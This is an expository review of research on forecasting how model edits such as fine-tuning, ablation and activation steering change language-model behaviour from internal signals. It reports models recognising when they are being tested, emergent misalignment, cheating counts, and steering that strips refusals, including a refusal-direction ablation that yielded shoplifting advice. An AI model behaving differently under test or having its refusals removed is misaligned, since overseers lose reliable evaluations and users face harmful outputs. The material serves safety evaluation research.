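# Predicting the Behavioral Effects of Model Edits from Internal Signals

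## What does it mean to predict an edit's effects without sampling outputs?

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. A model edit is any deliberate change to such a model after its main training, such as training it further on new data, removing some of its internal components, or adding a vector to its activations (the values it computes internally for a given input). Developers usually learn what an edit did through behavioral evaluation, in which they sample outputs on chosen prompts and score them. They can instead predict the change in behavior from an internal signal, which is a quantity computed from the model's weights or activations without sampling and scoring outputs.

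*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior as any property that some metric B can measure, and a behavioral shift as a change in B larger than a chosen threshold. In the paper's invented example, a medical assistant tells users to call for help on 85% of urgent prompts. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this rate to 90%, and a prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. If the threshold is ten percentage points, only the second change is a behavioral shift. Measuring B normally requires sampled text, but a forecast estimates the change in B without sampling from the edited model.

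### Why not simply sample

Cost is the plainest reason. To map the side effects of steering, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, needed about 128,000 generated texts per model. Models that reason at length before answering raise the price further: *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) puts resampling at dozens to hundreds of fresh trajectories per input, each of them thousands of forward passes long. (A forward pass is one run of the network over its input.)

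Drawing more samples does not fix a poor set of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists three faults of ordinary safety tests: they cover too few uses, they draw on a deliberately skewed selection of inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. There is good evidence for the third. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, and all 12 scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

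Evaluation awareness is not in itself a reason to stop sampling. Williams and colleagues propose improving the samples by regenerating replies to real conversations. Most internal checks also need prompts, and a model that is aware of a test may have different activations from one that is not. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses activations instead of generated replies partly to reduce sensitivity to evaluation awareness, but its results do not cover evaluation-aware models.

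The remaining reason to predict an edit's effects without sampling is that sampling can miss rare behaviors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the activations of small models to estimate probabilities too low to measure by random sampling.

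### The edits

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a vector called the residual stream and adds a contribution to it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. An edit can change the weights that compute the contributions, the contributions themselves, or the residual stream directly.

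Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and full fine-tuning can change all of its weights. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a chat model on a thousand examples of risky financial advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

A LoRA adapter does the same job with far fewer trained numbers. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training fits only a low-rank addition:

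ΔW = BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, r = 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) used adapters with r = 8 on two of the matrices in every attention layer of a small Llama model.

Ablation removes or replaces the contribution of a component or direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied a model that had become misaligned through financial-advice training. They selected five of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and replaced their contributions with those of the same heads in the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%.

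A factual edit aims to change one fact a model has stored, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some methods write the new fact into the weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes another method, which learns to turn a sentence into a "fact encoding", a vector that changes the model's stored knowledge when added to its activations.

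Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream at run time:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. The common recipe for v is a difference of means. One of the questions Braun uses offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model on two copies of the question, one ending in the letter for the immediate 10 dollars and the other in the letter for waiting, and records the activation at that letter. Averaging over many such questions (Braun used 250 per vector) and subtracting gives

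v = (mean activation with the impatient answer) − (mean activation with the patient answer)

If these means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 would move an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 4). Real activations have thousands of coordinates. A positive α is supposed to make the model more impatient and a negative α more patient. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that, on most datasets, this method beat the alternatives it tested.

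### The signals

A direction like v can also serve for measurement. Nghiem and colleagues built one for harmlessness by contrasting system prompts that describe a safe, responsible AI with prompts that describe an AI without safety constraints. They scaled the difference to length one and called it d. Projecting the model's mean activation on d, before and after fine-tuning, gives a change

Δs = (mean activation after − mean activation before) · d

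The bracketed term is the activation drift, and Δs is its component along the harmlessness direction. A direction that represents a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy, is called a persona vector.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations with known labels. Training adjusts the probe's weights until it predicts the labels well, whereas the difference of means only subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined.

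The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream partway through the network, showing which tokens score highest there. It needs no training. Given "Paris is the capital of", for example, the lens can show the layer at which "France" becomes the top token. Billa (2026) uses such prompts in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. The lens can also be applied to the difference between two sets of activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to avoid saying a secret word. The lens ranked that word high when applied to the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, which would have wrongly predicted that the model would say it.

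A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. For example, one feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The internal signal is how strongly each feature is active, or how much its activation changes after an edit.

Finally, one can measure the weight change ΔW itself. The simplest measure is its overall size, and Paul adds measures of its shape, such as how much a single direction dominates it. Computing these measures requires no prompts or forward passes, so a platform could run the check when a user uploads an adapter.

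### Before the edit, after it, or at the output

Researchers use words like "predict" for procedures that differ a good deal in what they require.

A pre-edit forecast is made before the edited model exists, using the original model and a specification of the edit, such as a steering vector, a list of heads to remove or a training set. For example, Ong and colleagues fit a linear map that estimates how a change at one layer will appear a few layers later, then use probes to read which behaviors the resulting change resembles. They make the forecast without steering the model, but they fit the map and the probes on between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary outputs per model, scored by a judge model.

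A post-edit readout starts from the edited model and runs only forward passes. Nghiem and colleagues feed 115 neutral prompts to a partly fine-tuned model and read the activation at the last input token, before the model writes anything. They then use a regression to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the drift in activations. Fitting that regression did require sampling outputs, because the researchers calibrated it on the measured behavior of 624 saved checkpoints. Since the edit has already been made, the method predicts the result of an evaluation that hasn't been run yet. Readings of ΔW are also post-edit readouts.

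It is reasonable to say that both procedures work from internal signals alone at the moment of use, because neither samples text from the edited model whose behavior it predicts. The sampling happened earlier, to fit the predictor, and it is useful only if the predictor is still accurate for the next edit.

Related work predicts the behavior of unedited models. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained predictors on up to 500,000 prompts, with four sampled answers each, to forecast the average activation of an answer from the activations of the prompt. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses a linear probe to estimate how likely a reasoning model is to show a behavior later. These results make it plausible that a forward pass over a prompt contains information about text the model has yet to write. They don't show whether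 a predictor fitted on the original model stays accurate after an edit.

The borderline case is where the researcher runs the edited model once and reads the probability of a particular continuation. Billa steers prompts whose answer is London toward "Paris" and, in the main experiments, measures success as the rise in the target token's probability. Haseeb and Tahir score whole prepared answers. They average the log-probabilities of the tokens in a misaligned answer, do the same for an aligned answer to the same prompt, and take the difference. This method takes little compute and has no sampling noise because it samples no text. But the probabilities are the model's output, so reading them is already a narrow measurement of behavior. Even the logit lens measures behavior in this way at the last layer, where it returns the next-token probabilities.

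Token probabilities can be a poor guide to what a model writes. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their preference score "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". On ten validation prompts, three misaligned models had almost the same average shift in preference (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), but their rates of misaligned text on another set of prompts were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared the habit a model gave the highest probability with the one it showed most often when acting as an agent, and across four models the two matched only 28.3% of the time. For multiple-choice benchmarks, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that choosing the most likely answer gave much lower scores than letting the model write one.

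In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, the difference-of-means recipe did best on most datasets with both multiple-choice answers and free text, so rankings of methods may carry over between the two formats even where rates do not. Still, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) criticized earlier steering studies for failing to capture open-ended writing, and the criticism applies to any forecast checked only against token probabilities. Such a forecast may use purely internal signals, as Billa's does, and still predict only a narrow range of behavior.

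### What to forecast, and how to score it

Someone steering a model toward shorter answers may ask whether the answers will change in length at all, in which direction, and by how much. Direction matters because a steering vector can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. They may also ask about side effects, meaning changes in behaviors the edit was not meant to affect. For instance, more concise models can also come across as less expert.

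Success on one of these questions does not guarantee success on another. Among misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half, the sampling-based method of Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, but it could still be far off on size. For one form of cheating, "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, while the actual figure was 35.2.

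How to score a prediction depends on the question. The made-up example below gives the predicted and measured percentages of misaligned answers for five fine-tuned models.

| Model | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 10 |
| E | 20 | 30 |

Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores how far apart the values are. It is 1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order and around 0 for no relation. Here only C and D have swapped places, so the correlation is 0.9. Ong and colleagues prefer a rank score because a judge's grades have an order but no fixed spacing, and because the order of side effects was more reproducible than their exact size.

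A model counts as dangerous if its measured rate exceeds 6%, and the monitor flags it if its predicted rate exceeds 6%. D and E are dangerous, but the monitor flags C and E. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the monitor misses. It misses D, one of two, so the rate is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of safe models that the monitor flags. It flags C, one of three, so the rate is 33%.

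AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It does not depend on the flagging threshold. The predicted scores rank five of the six possible pairs correctly (the error is putting D below C), so the AUROC is 0.83. For comparison, the 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use.

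Predictions can rank models well and still be useless for flagging dangerous ones. Dividing every prediction in the table by four leaves the Spearman correlation and the AUROC unchanged, but it lowers the highest prediction to 5%, so the monitor flags nothing and misses both dangerous models.

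## Can one tell in advance whether a steering vector will change its target behavior?

Steering vectors often fail, and a good average effect can hide the failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions, covering personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they measured the model's propensity, which is the output score (logit) of the answer that shows the behavior minus the score of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. If propensity rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, for example, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector has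 the opposite of its intended effect.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, partly because of the answer format. Some vectors moved the model more easily toward option B than option A, or toward "Yes" than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vectors.

The same study gives some reason to think that steerability is predictable. The datasets' steerability in one model correlated at 0.77 with their steerability in the other, even though the models differed in size, architecture and training data. If the same behaviors are hard to steer in both models, the cause may be a property of how models represent those behaviors that one can measure beforehand. Researchers have tried two main kinds of measurement. One uses the logit lens to check whether a concept lines up with the right output tokens, and the other checks how far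 apart the activations are with and without the behavior.

### Forecasts from the logit lens

Billa proposes a Linear Accessibility Profile, which consists of three numbers for each layer ℓ. The most important is A_lin, the accuracy of the logit lens:

A_lin(ℓ) = (prompts on which the lens at layer ℓ ranks the correct token first) / (all prompts)

In the best layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B, the lens ranked the correct answer first on 28% of prompts about capitals and other geography, so the peak A_lin was 0.28. Calculating A_lin requires prompts with known one-token answers, but not a steered model.

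An activation may also contain the answer in a form that the output layer can't yet read. To estimate how often this happens, Billa trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the activation before the output layer reads it. If A_mlp is the accuracy after this correction, the probe gap is

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

For geography, A_mlp reached 1.00 and the gap was 0.72. These figures may overstate how much information was already in the activations, because Gemma itself answered only 60% of these prompts correctly and the added network may have learned some of the answers during its own training.

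Perturbation sensitivity, λ, measures how strongly the output scores react to a small random push:

λ(ℓ) = average of ‖f(h + aε) − f(h)‖ / a

Here f(h) is the list of output scores that the model computes from the activation h, ε is a random vector of length one, and a is 1% of the length of h. If a push of length 0.5 moves the scores by 200, λ is 400. A high λ suggests that a steering vector will have erratic effects at that layer.

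The argument for A_lin starts from the output layer, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size, s, before multiplying it by the output matrix W. Call the resulting token scores C(h). If adding a steering vector d hardly changes the size of the vector, s stays about the same, and

C(h + d) ≈ W(h + d)/s = Wh/s + Wd/s = C(h) + C(d)

where C(d) stands for Wd/s. In other words, steering adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and one can read these amounts by projecting d through the output layer.

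In a small invented example, a model has three coordinates and three tokens, and s is 1. The rows of W are (2, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2, 0) for "London" and (1, 1, 0) for "Rome". The activation is h = (1, 2, 0) and the steering vector is d = (1.5, −0.5, 0). The entry for "Paris" in C(d) is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

| Token | Score before | C(d) | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
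| Paris | 2 | +3 | 5 | 9% | 67% |
| London | 4 | −1 | 3 | 67% | 9% |
| Rome | 3 | +1 | 4 | 24% | 24% |

The vector (0, 0, 5) is longer, but it changes none of the scores, because W gives the third coordinate zero weight. It might still separate Paris prompts from London prompts perfectly. Billa found a similar result in a real model, Gemma. Linear probes classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

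The approximation leaves out the layers between the edit and the output. A vector added at layer 10 passes through the later layers, and one of them could use the third coordinate to change the first two. The argument is therefore strongest for edits near the end of the network.

Billa uses A_lin and A_mlp to distinguish three regimes:

- If A_mlp is low, the concept is not yet in the residual stream, and no steering method can work.
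- If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the concept is present but doesn't line up with the output tokens. Difference-of-means steering fails, though other methods, such as amplifying SAE features, might succeed.
- If A_lin is high, difference-of-means steering should work.

A demonstration with London and Paris fits this scheme. Steering Gemma toward "Paris" at layer 22, where A_lin was 0.20, made it complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, where A_lin was zero, changed nothing. The claim that no method can work when A_mlp is low is more speculative because it relies on a single type of trained network. Billa leaves the prediction about SAE features for later work.

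### How good are the logit-lens forecasts?

The main test used 24 controlled families of concepts. Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with similar prompt templates and roughly equal numbers of prompts for each answer. Billa compared each family's peak A_lin with the largest increase that steering produced in the target token's probability at any layer. The Spearman correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

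Without these controls, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant across families that differed in number of possible answers, prompt format and number of examples. Someone deciding whether to steer on arithmetic or on geography would face these same uncontrolled differences.

Much of the high correlation also comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models, but each of those has only 10 to 14 such families.

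Billa's rule of thumb is to expect failure if the peak A_lin is below 0.05 and probable success if it is above 0.1. On Gemma, one of the models used to set these thresholds, low values predicted failure much more reliably than high values predicted success. Steering raised the target probability by less than 0.01 in all eight families below 0.05 whose effect was measured, but it also raised it by less than 0.04 in five of the twelve families above 0.1.

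A_lin failed most clearly as a predictor on odd and even numbers, where it peaked at 0.27 but the best gain was 0.006. When Billa projected the steering vector through the output layer, the target token "odd" ranked below 13,000th. A_lin can miss such a problem because it measures how well the lens recovers correct answers, not where the steering vector points.

The target's entry in C(d) was a somewhat worse predictor than A_lin, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 on three models, against 0.86 to 0.90 for A_lin. One would expect the opposite if projection through the output layer were the whole explanation, which suggests that it is not. A_lin may also reflect whether the model can answer the prompts correctly. On prompts that Gemma got wrong, the lens was right at most 17% of the time.

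The evidence is weaker for choosing a layer than for choosing a concept. Across five concepts and the 26 layers of Gemma, A_lin correlated with the steering effect at 0.78. But both tend to rise with depth, and the partial correlation was 0.51 once Billa controlled for layer number. A_lin does improve on simply steering at a late layer, though perhaps not by much. Always steering at the second-to-last layer did exactly as well as using A_lin to choose the layer on three of the five concepts. On the other two, it raised the target probability by 0.120 instead of 0.130, and by 0.066 instead of 0.084.

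The forecast may save little work for a one-token answer, because a direct test takes only one steered forward pass per prompt and layer. Billa estimates that the profile takes about 30 times less compute than trying every layer of a 32-layer model, but both take little compute compared with judging full replies. The forecast may be more useful for screening many concepts on a small model before steering a large one. A_lin on Qwen-1.5B correlated at 0.85 with steering effects on Llama-8B.

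### Forecasts from separability

The other family of predictors uses the activations from which the steering vector is built, rather than the output layer. These predictors measure how cleanly the activations with the behavior separate from those without it.

Braun studied this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 of the kind of two-option datasets that Tan and colleagues used, testing each vector on 500 new questions. One predictor is the discriminability index d′. To compute it, one draws a line through the two mean activations, projects every activation onto that line, and takes

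d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups on the line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations.

Suppose the means are at −1 and 1, so that steering at strength 1 moves every activation two units in the positive direction. If both groups are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and steering raises the share of "without" activations on the positive side of zero from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is only 1, and the share rises from 31% to 69%. The vector is the same in both cases, but when the groups overlap more, an activation's position on the line is a weaker indicator of the behavior, and the same shift changes the share less.

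Overlap can explain weak steering, but not why some questions move the wrong way. To explain that, Braun measures directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each question's activation difference. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) Suppose two questions have an activation difference of (3, 0) and a third has (−3, 0). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), which pushes the third question in the wrong direction. The disagreement also makes the vector short, since each difference has length 3 and their average has length 1. In Braun's data, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable.

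Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Higher d′ and higher directional agreement were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The researchers built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. No type was clearly best, and the same datasets remained hard to steer.

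These results come from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure steerability. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

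SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behavior + total variance without it)

Here μ is the steering vector, and the total variance of a group is the sum of its variances over all coordinates. If μ has length 4 and each group has a total variance of 8, the SNR is 16/16 = 1.

Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the Pearson correlation between SNR and steerability (a measure of how well a straight line fits the values) was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Directional agreement did almost as well. The observations aren't all independent, because neighboring layers usually have similar activations. However, the result doesn't depend only on some layers or datasets being generally easier. Pooled over all the models, the Pearson correlation was 0.74 whether controlling for layer or for dataset. The Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, were 0.72 and 0.56 respectively,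 so SNR seems better at ranking behaviors at a given layer than at ranking layers for a given behavior.

To find out why SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations that mixed a known direction for the behavior with many unrelated features. Over 6,000 runs, SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the known direction, but only weakly (−0.33) with the number of unrelated features active at once. This suggests that a high SNR indicates the examples were clean enough to recover the right direction.

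But the artificial data assume that there is one true direction to recover, which may not hold for behaviors that are hard to steer. More examples should help if that direction exists and the estimate is noisy, but not if the behavior doesn't correspond to a single direction. Braun's data favor the explanation that there is no single direction, at least for those datasets. Most vectors built from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector built from 500 pairs, so the vectors for hard datasets were mostly stable but still steered unreliably.

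The choice of separation measure also matters. Braun found that a trained classifier could separate the activations with little overlap even on a dataset that was hard to steer. Similarly, accurate probes at Gemma's early layers did not predict whether steering would work there. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups. The useful measures are stricter and test whether the groups are far apart relative to their spread, or whether individual examples align with the steering vector.

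### Predicting success from the first few tokens

A_lin and SNR predict an average over many prompts, but someone steering a chatbot may want to know whether a given strength will work on a particular prompt. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, predict this from the start of the steered reply.

Their method runs the steered model only briefly. For each candidate strength, the steered model processes the prompt and writes the first six tokens of its reply. The unsteered model then processes the prompt and those same tokens in a single forward pass. The method compares the activations from the two runs at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, at selected layers from the steering layer to 15 layers above it. Since the text is identical in both runs, any difference comes from the steering. The method is a compromise between an internal forecast and ordinary sampling, because it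 samples a few tokens from the edited model but doesn't need to finish or judge the reply.

The comparison yields features such as how far the activation has moved, how much of that movement lies along the steering vector, and how both change from token to token. A set of decision trees takes these features, the steering strength, and the vector's length, and predicts one of three outcomes. Steering succeeds if the reply answers the prompt coherently and shows the concept. It is too weak if the concept is missing, and too strong if the reply no longer makes sense.

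To train this predictor, Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million full replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. GPT-5-nano labeled the outcomes, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

The predictor was scored with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three outcomes. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of its actual cases that the predictor finds. For difference-of-means vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on new prompts with concepts from the training data, and about 0.70 on 30 concepts that were not in the training data. The predictor was best at identifying steering that was too strong. It misclassified between 20% and 37% of successes as steering that was too weak.

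On familiar concepts, the steering strength and the vector's length were enough for a fairly good prediction without any steered tokens. Predictions from these two numbers scored 0.78 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.80 for the full set of features, but the gap was about 0.10 or more on the other two models. On unfamiliar concepts, predictions from the two numbers scored only 0.52 to 0.64, while the full set scored 0.69 to 0.72. The activations are therefore most useful for new concepts, where a forecast is also most needed.

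Fan and colleagues then used the predictor to search for a good strength. It ranked all the candidate strengths for a prompt, and the researchers generated full replies for up to 20 of the highest-ranked ones, stopping at the first success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens. It needed about 40% as many tokens as a simple search that starts with the weakest strength and stops when one works.

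A steered trial can also be run at low strength instead of being kept short. The method in *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) uses measurements of the model's activations and its response to weak steering to forecast the benefit and side effects at other strengths. It then either picks one strength or recommends not steering.

### Do these forecasts work for traits such as sycophancy?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, has no single correct token. A sycophantic reply might begin with "Great idea" or just leave out a criticism. To compute A_lin for such a trait, one would first have to choose tokens to represent it. Billa suggests workarounds such as using only the first token of an answer, adding up the probabilities of many related tokens, or repeating the calculation at each step of the reply. No one has yet tested these ideas systematically.

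Billa studied one open-ended behavior, the refusal of harmful requests by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but used separability instead of A_lin. Steering had stronger effects at layers that better separated harmful from harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.945 over the eight layers tested. Subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model comply with requests such as how to shoplift, while subtracting it at layer 0 did nothing. This is encouraging, but refusal is probably an easy case because refusals tend to start with a few stock phrases.

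Choosing layers by A_lin may also miss the best ones for steering traits. In the four transformers where Billa tracked A_lin, it stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers. But when Tan and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions about traits, they chose layer 13 of 32. Later layers may turn a trait direction into suitable words, and the approximation C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d) omits this step.

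Separability is easier to apply to sycophancy because it needs only examples with and without the trait. But the studies that covered many datasets measured the effect of steering as a change in the scores of two answer options. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work in which such scores generally tracked the same trait in free text, but generated no text themselves.

Two-option questions can't show when steering makes a model incoherent. When models wrote free text, Fan and colleagues found that success first rose with steering strength, then fell as the replies became incoherent. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of steered replies succeeded, depending on the model and type of vector. A vector could count as highly steerable because it keeps raising the score of the sycophantic option, even at strengths where the model can no longer write a sensible reply.

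Broad traits are not necessarily harder to steer than narrow ones. In the same data, steering succeeded 13% to 27% of the time for personas and topics, but only 7% to 15% for surface features such as emojis or uppercase text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some surface features, such as using exactly three bullet points, were very hard to produce. Still, it gives little support for the idea that steering works best when a concept is closely tied to particular tokens.

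For sycophancy, then, low separability is a good reason to doubt that steering will work in conversation, but high separability is not enough to show that it will. Fan and colleagues' collection would allow a more direct test. For each of its 150 concepts, it includes 50 positive and 50 negative examples, from which one could compute SNR, and the results for full replies at each steering strength.

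## Which other behaviors will a steering vector change?

A steering vector that works as intended can still make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors that a developer might want for ordinary reasons. The first made models more willing to answer. It was built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, and it cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The second made models write in JSON, a structured data format, and raised Llama-2-7B's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

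The researchers then gave the steered models 400 undisguised harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B. The first result is not very surprising, since the compliance vector was designed to point away from refusal, but JSON formatting has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its reply, which is also where steering changed the token probabilities most. On this account, the JSON vector would make refusal less likely by starting the reply with a curly bracket instead of the usual apology.

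### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues looked for side effects much more widely. They steered each of 67 behaviors, including empathy, initiative, brevity, careful use of numbers and strictness in refusing, and measured how all the others changed in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each behavior, they built a difference-of-means vector and found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then steered at five strengths within that range, sampling four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. This produced about 128,000 texts per model (67 behaviors × 5 strengths × 4 replies × 96 prompts). A judge model scored every text for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

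The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior (the source) and a column for each measured behavior (the target). To fill in a cell, the researchers fitted a line to the target's score against steering strength for each prompt, and averaged the slopes:

M_ij = average slope of behavior j's score when steering behavior i

The total change in score is M_ij times the width of the range of strengths. For example, if a score falls by 5 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.1 wide, the side effect is −0.5 points.

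Some vectors did not reliably change the behavior they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 working source vectors on the three models. Between 33% and 50% of the source-target pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward explaining its policies clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09, one of the largest side effects. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

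A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end, models volunteer suggestions, give examples and explain step by step, and at the other they are terse. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects, so a judge's preference for longer replies can't explain most of them. About half of the significant effects remained mostly intact after the researchers removed the dominant pattern.

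The matrix depends heavily on the judge. A second judge model ranked a subset of the texts in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.93), but a human rater agreed well with the judge on only four of the 15 behaviors checked. There is therefore strong evidence that the side effects change how judge models score the texts, but weaker evidence that people would notice them.

### Why cosine similarity fails

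Finding side effects by comparing steering vectors with one another would take much less compute, because it requires no generated text. If two vectors point in opposite directions, one might expect steering toward one behavior to suppress the other.

However, the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, while their side effects on each other's behaviors often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Any symmetric measure will predict the wrong sign in one direction for each of these pairs. The reversals are probably not noise, because both signs held up in at least 95% of tests on random halves of the prompts.

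Symmetry accounts for only part of cosine similarity's error. If A changes B by +0.6 and B changes A by −0.2, the best symmetric prediction is their average, +0.2, for both. Predicting every pair this way would miss about 35% to 41% of the total squared effect in the three matrices. Cosine similarity explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models when Ong and colleagues used it to predict the effects of behaviors left out of the fit.

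The best of several corrected versions reached 23%. But the best version differed between models, and choosing it would require the cross-effect matrix.

### Forecasting a side effect from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues use the steering vector v for the source and a linear probe r for the target. The probe estimates the judge's score from activations a few layers after the steering layer. In Gemma-3-4B, they steer at layer 16 and apply the probe at layer 20.

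Let h₁₆ and h₂₀ be the activations at these layers. The probe assumes that the target's score is roughly linear in the later activation:

score ≈ ⟨h₂₀, r⟩ + b

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and b is a constant. A second linear fit, the propagation map W, predicts the later activation from the earlier one:

h₂₀ ≈ Wh₁₆ + c

Steering replaces h₁₆ with h₁₆ + αv, so the later activation becomes

W(h₁₆ + αv) + c = (Wh₁₆ + c) + αWv

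The term in brackets is the prediction without steering, so steering adds αWv. Passing this change through the probe gives

change in score ≈ α⟨Wv, r⟩

The constants and the original activation drop out, so the forecast is the same for every prompt. When α is positive, steering amplifies the target if ⟨Wv, r⟩ is positive and suppresses it if ⟨Wv, r⟩ is negative.

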